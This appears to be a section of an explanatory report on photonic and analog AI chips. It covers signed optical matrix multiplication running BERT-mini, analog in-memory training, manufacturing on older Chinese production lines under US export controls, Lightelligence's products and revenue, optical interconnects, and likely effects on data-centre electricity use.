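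A more recent experiment included attention. In *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a 16 × 16 optical matrix to run BERT-mini, a four-layer transformer, on news articles in four categories.

Queries, keys and weights can all be negative, but brightness can't, so the chip represents each input as the difference in brightness between two wavelengths. For example, −0.4 becomes 0.3 at one wavelength and 0.7 at the other. To multiply by a weight of 0.6, the chip sends 80% of the first wavelength and 20% of the second to one output, which adds up to 0.38. The other output receives the rest, 0.62. The difference between the outputs is −0.24, which is 0.6 × −0.4.

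The optical chip did the main matrix multiplications, including those between queries and keys and between attention shares and values. A computer handled softmax, the other nonlinear functions, normalization and the additions between layers. Since the chip holds only 256 weights, the researchers had to cut each large matrix into tiles. A 256 × 256 matrix takes 256 tiles, and a model with 7 billion weights would take 27 million.

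Average accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 93.0% for the fully electronic version. The published accuracies for the four categories are all multiples of 2%, which would fit a test of 50 articles per category. In that case the difference would be five articles out of 200. The hardware remained stable when the team repeated a matrix operation 60 times. Precision averaged 9.84 bits and was 9.64 bits in the last cycle.

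Ren and colleagues calculated a peak speed of 51.2 TOPS from the bandwidth of the input modulators, not by running BERT-mini. By the usual count, multiplying by a 16 × 16 matrix 50 billion times a second amounts to 25.6 TOPS. The higher figure apparently counts the two wavelengths separately, although together they carry one signed number. The design is fastest when the weights stay fixed while many inputs pass through. Attention is less suitable because both of the matrices it multiplies keep changing.

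### Training

Running a trained model takes one multiplication, Wx, of each weight matrix W by its input x. Training takes two more: Wᵀδ, which sends the errors δ backwards through the network, and δxᵀ, which is used to change the weights. Ren and colleagues did all three multiplications on their optical chip. They trained a two-layer network to separate 200 points into two classes, and it reached 94% accuracy after 80 passes through the points. Because the training used the chip's actual outputs, it could adapt to flaws in the hardware.

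The hardest part of using analog memory is changing the weights. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) explains that a pulse that raises a cell's conductance often has a different effect from one that lowers it. If each upward pulse adds 3 units and each downward pulse removes 2, ten of each leave the conductance 10 units too high instead of cancelling out. The size of the steps also varies with the conductance and from cell to cell, so the weights in different cells drift towards different values.

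Calculating the changes digitally avoids this, but an N × N matrix then needs about N² digital operations per update, which loses much of the speed gained from analog multiplication. The IBM-led team instead collects the changes in a separate analog array and periodically reverses their sign so constant errors cancel out. In one version, a digital processor also tracks each cell's recent average and measures changes against it. In simulations, both methods trained standard test networks to full accuracy, and the researchers estimate that they would run about 100 times faster than adding up the changes digitally.

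## Manufacturing, export controls and commercial use

China cannot freely buy the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Photonic and analog chips attract interest there partly because Chinese factories can already make much of the hardware on older production lines.

### Chips from older production lines

Chipmakers name their processes in nanometres. A smaller number broadly means smaller transistors, which use less energy and allow more to fit on a chip. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, made ACCEL's electronics on its standard 180-nanometre process, a generation that dates from around 2000. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a 4-nanometre-class process, which requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

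ACCEL can use such an old process because it needs few transistors. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs a thousand or more transistors, while ACCEL multiplies a photocurrent by +1 or −1 by closing one of two switches. The glass plate performs most of the other computation. Its smallest features are 9.2 micrometres wide, about 50 times the 180 nanometres of the electronic process. Chen and colleagues describe the plates as low-cost.

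A newer manufacturing process would still help. The photodiode covers only 9.14% of each 35-micrometre-wide pixel in ACCEL, so most of the light reaching the array misses the photodiodes. Smaller transistors would leave more room for them. Chen's team also expects a more advanced process to greatly reduce the power used by the control unit, which accounts for only 14% of ACCEL's energy use if the laser is counted but more than half if it is not.

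Resistive memory (RRAM) also suits older production lines. The RRAM chips in Peking University's October 2025 equation solver came from a commercial 40-nanometre line. A factory can build RRAM cells between the layers of metal wiring above the transistors, which adds a few steps to an existing process. Smaller transistors alone would not make the cells more precise, because much of the error comes from the memory material.

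### Optical parts that need special production

The optical parts are harder to make on a standard production line, even though their features are large. ACCEL's plates have eight depths, from 0 to 1,050 nanometres. A manufacturer can etch these in three rounds, by 150, 300 and 600 nanometres, protecting different areas each time. An area exposed in the first and third rounds ends up 750 nanometres deep. Each 150-nanometre step shifts green light by about an eighth of a wavelength, so the etch depths and the alignment between rounds must both be accurate.

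LightGen needs several such layers, with finer features, and an array of fibres between them. Standard chip factories do not assemble glass layers and fibres. A single-mode fibre for green light has a core only about 3 to 4 micrometres wide, and even a slight misalignment between layers degrades LightGen's images.

Photonic processors on silicon avoid the stacked glass but are difficult to make in other ways. Silicon emits light poorly, so manufacturers usually make the lasers from another material and attach them. They also have to join the photonic chip to an electronic one. In its share prospectus, Shanghai Xizhi Technology (2026), better known as Lightelligence, lists process integration and yield (the share of finished units that work) among the obstacles to mass-producing its next processor. If assembly takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, about 60% of the units will work.

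*China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds* (Kong, 2026) describes a faster method for making complex three-dimensional optical structures in parallel, developed by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Hong Kong and other institutions and published in *Advanced Materials* in July 2026. The method could make it practical to produce shapes that now take too long to make in quantity. ACCEL and LightGen would probably gain less, since ordinary lithography can already pattern a whole flat plate at once. Manufacturers would also still have to align the structures and attach lasers and electronics.

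### A way round the chip limits

Since 15 January 2026, the US has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries.

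A processor made on a Chinese 180- or 40-nanometre line needs neither an imported GPU nor an advanced lithography machine. Lightelligence's experience offers some practical support for this argument. Its last production run with leading foundries was in June 2024, and it moved later projects to Chinese foundries after the US announced new export rules at the end of that year. The company reports that these foundries largely meet its needs, that the move caused no major disruption, and that the manufacturing process limits its optical computing units less than it limits electronic ones.

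Such chips could also help companies with a limited supply of GPUs. If a company used 10% of its GPU time for recommendation calculations that an analog processor could do, moving that work would free the GPU time for language models, even though the analog processor could not run a language model itself.

But the same companies would still need GPUs or other electronic processors. According to the prospectus, Lightelligence's optical cards handle matrix multiplication and other linear calculations, while the electronic processor handles general computing, control and nonlinear operations. The company also describes the software for optical computing as immature and says few developers know the technology, whereas Nvidia's customers can use software that developers have refined for many years.

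The electronics around an analog chip can still need advanced manufacturing. Converters use most of the power in Peking University's model of a factorization processor, and digital memory and control logic benefit from smaller transistors. An older process may therefore be good enough for a small sensor like ACCEL but put a large data-centre processor at a disadvantage.

For now, the chips can take over some calculations from scarce GPUs, but training or running large models without GPUs would require overcoming the chips' limits on memory, precision and updating weights.

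### The Shanghai laboratory

In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where LightGen was developed, opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. In *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs*, Stan (2026) names Lightelligence as the other partner and interprets the laboratory as part of a strategy to get around US export controls.

The laboratory will study chip designs, optical components, algorithms, commercial uses and ways to combine photonics with silicon electronics. Its director, the photonics professor Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power". *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab* (Jiang, 2026) also reports Zou's view that researchers must still solve fundamental scientific problems before the chips can reach their theoretical performance.

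This caution is especially useful coming from the head of a laboratory that promotes the technology. It also applies to LightGen, whose theoretical speed is about 160,000 times its measured speed.

Lightelligence says larger optical matrices are one of its remaining challenges. Doubling the width of a square matrix quadruples the number of entries, and each additional component can cause loss, error or failure.

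### Lightelligence's products and revenue

Lightelligence listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 28 April 2026. It raised HK$2.906 billion (about $371 million), including proceeds from shares sold under an over-allotment option, according to Fangda, a law firm that advised on the listing. Yicai Global's *China's Xizhi Tech Pops in Hong Kong Trading Debut* reported that the share price rose 384% on the first day. This valued the company at about $10.4 billion, almost 700 times its 2025 revenue.

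Kenny Ng Lai-yin, a strategist at Everbright Securities International, told China Daily (2026) that Lightelligence had yet to generate meaningful revenue and profit, and that investors were betting on large earnings once the industry grows.

The company has two businesses. Its optical links carry data between ordinary electronic chips, while its optical computing products do arithmetic with light. The prospectus and Shanghai Xizhi Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) give the following figures, in millions of yuan:

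| Period | Revenue from optical links | Revenue from optical computing | Total revenue | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 264.0 |
| 2024 | 47.0 | 13.2 | 60.2 | 296.4 |
| 2025 | 84.3 | 22.1 | 106.4 | 271.5 |
| First half of 2026 | 60.7 | 19.1 | 79.8 | 147.1 |

The adjusted loss excludes share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of investors' preferred shares and similar instruments. With these items included, the company lost 3.26 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, of which 2.92 billion was a non-cash change in the value of those shares and instruments.

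Lightelligence's optical computing revenue fell after 2023 because most of it had come from development services, which the company has since scaled back. Sales of its computing products rose from 4.6 million yuan in 2023 to 20.2 million in 2025. The 2025 total included 11.9 million yuan from AI infrastructure, the first sales the company had recorded for that use. The rest came from research uses.

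Lightelligence spent 350 million yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than four times its total revenue. Other income, a category that includes government grants, also exceeded revenue, at 121 million yuan. The Hong Kong exchange classes Lightelligence as a "Pre-Commercial Company", meaning it has not met the revenue requirement for a commercial technology company. The company warns in its results that it may never meet it.

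Lightelligence's main optical computing product is the Tianshu card, also called PACE 2, which fits into a server like a GPU. In July 2026 the company introduced LightCube, a compact computer built around this card. Its first use is an access-control system for hundreds of employees at Lightelligence's offices. This shows that an optical processor can work outside a laboratory, but access control is not a demanding test of computing power, and the company is its own customer. Lightelligence next plans to use LightCube to run AI models that help its engineers design chips.

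Another product, Gazelle, lets researchers and students test optical algorithms. Lightelligence provided it for a national chip-design contest in 2026 that attracted 150 teams from more than 60 universities. The contest may help ease the shortage of developers who can program such hardware.

Lightelligence designed its next processor, PACE 3, to run large AI models and to let several cards work together. By the time of the interim announcement, the company had sent both the photonic and the electronic chip to be manufactured and had received the photonic one back. It still had to test the complete system. According to the prospectus, it aims to deliver engineering samples to customers in the first half of 2027.

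### Why optical links are ahead of optical arithmetic

An optical link only has to deliver data unchanged, whereas an optical processor has to calculate with it. The link also carries the data as zeros and ones, so it tolerates small disturbances that would change the result of an analog calculation.

Optical links also leave the rest of the data centre largely unchanged. The GPUs still do the arithmetic, so engineers don't have to adapt each AI model to imprecise hardware. According to the prospectus, the links work mainly at the level of physical signals and do not depend on a particular data protocol. They have to convert signals between electricity and light, but data centres already accept this drawback because copper wires can carry large amounts of data only over short distances.

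Large AI models make the links more important because thousands of GPUs have to exchange intermediate results. In an ordinary network, a switch converts arriving light into electrical signals, reads where the data should go and converts the signals back into light. An optical circuit switch saves time and power by redirecting the beam itself, but it works best when data follows the same route for a while.

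Lightelligence uses this method in LightSphere X, a system for connecting GPUs. In July 2026, the company announced a cluster of several thousand GPUs that uses the system. According to the prospectus, LightSphere X raises model FLOPs utilization, the share of a cluster's theoretical arithmetic capacity that a model uses, by more than 50%. If this is a relative increase, a cluster that had used 30% of its capacity would use more than 45%. The gain on other clusters would depend on how much time their GPUs spend waiting for data.

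Engineers are also moving the light sources and detectors closer to the processors. Near-packaged optics puts them beside the chip's package, and co-packaged optics puts them inside it, which shortens the copper connection from centimetres to millimetres. By mid-2026, Lightelligence had begun providing sample hardware with near-packaged optics, while co-packaged optics was at an earlier stage of testing.

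The market for optical components is already large. Accelink, a Chinese manufacturer, had revenue of 6.61 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 张's *光迅科技上半年净利润大增56%，AI需求驱动光器件景气持续*. That is almost 350 times Lightelligence's revenue from optical computing in the same period. Lumentum, a US maker of lasers and other optical products, increased its annual revenue by 83% to $3.01 billion. Its chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said data centres are adopting optical links "as a primary means of connectivity", according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*.

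Lightelligence expects optical links to provide most of its revenue until 2027, and PACE 3 and later optical processors to reach wider commercial use in the three to five years after that. It does not expect optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale until after about 2035. Its prospectus cites forecasts from the market research firm Frost & Sullivan that the Chinese market for optical links within large groups of GPUs will be worth 270.4 billion yuan in 2031, compared with 2.55 billion for optical computing, the technology for which the company is better known. These forecasts deserve caution because they appear in a share prospectus.

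An experiment at Peking University suggests that links between chips could greatly speed up distributed inference, which means running a trained model across several chips. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reports that researchers including Shu Haowen and Wang Xingjun made it more than 100 times faster while using one-ninth of the usual computing resources.

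The researchers connected field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) rather than GPUs. FPGAs are electronic chips whose circuits users can rearrange, and the silicon photonic transceivers linking them carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, per second. Nvidia's direct links between H100s can carry up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the transceivers' speed alone would not explain a hundredfold gain over a modern GPU cluster.

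By Amdahl's law, faster communication alone could make a system 100 times faster only if the system had spent at least 99% of its time waiting for data. The Peking University team combined the links with specific algorithms, which probably account for part of the improvement. If the 100-fold speedup and the ninefold reduction in computing resources come from the same test, each unit of computing resources did about 900 times as much work per second. The experiment is therefore good evidence for designing links and algorithms together, but its results can't be used to predict how much faster an existing GPU cluster would become.

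### The likely effect on electricity use

Chen and colleagues suggest using ACCEL in wearable devices, robots, self-driving cars, factory inspection and medical diagnosis. In such uses, a chip can process light directly from a scene and perform a narrow task with weights that seldom change. These tasks suit photonic and analog chips best, but other tasks use most of the electricity in AI data centres.

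A large energy ratio can still mean a small saving. To classify 30 images a second from one camera, an A100 that used 18.5 millijoules per image would need 0.56 watts. ACCEL would save almost all of that, or about 5 kilowatt-hours per camera in a year of continuous use. For a million cameras, the saving would be about 0.56 megawatts, as much as 1,400 A100s use at full power, and large AI companies run far more GPUs than that. Half a watt matters much more in a pair of smart glasses, where it could determine whether the battery lasts all day.

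In data centres, the energy saved also depends on how much of the GPUs' work an analog chip can do. If factorization accounted for 5% of a company's GPU electricity, even an analog circuit that used no energy would reduce that electricity use by only 5%.

Measurements do not yet suggest that programmable photonic processors would run large models more efficiently than GPUs. Lightmatter's processor has run standard neural networks, but its measured efficiency is lower than the H100's rated efficiency. PACE solves optimization problems rather than running language models. Photonic processors are still improving, and more efficient versions could change this, but GPUs are improving too.

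Adoption will also take time. Frost & Sullivan estimates that optical computing chips made up less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025 and could reach 20% by 2040. If each chip handles a similar amount of work, even optical chips that used no electricity would have saved less than 0.5% of the energy for inference in 2025. The saving could be as much as 20% by 2040, but only if the forecast is right and the chips can run the models in use then.

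Optical links could have an effect sooner because they work with the GPUs that already run large models. GPUs draw power even while they wait for data. If better links raised a cluster's utilization from 30% to 45%, a job that took 90 hours would take 60. At constant power, the job would use a third less electricity, but the actual saving would be smaller because GPUs draw more power when busy. If companies used the 30 hours saved to run more jobs, their total electricity use would not fall.
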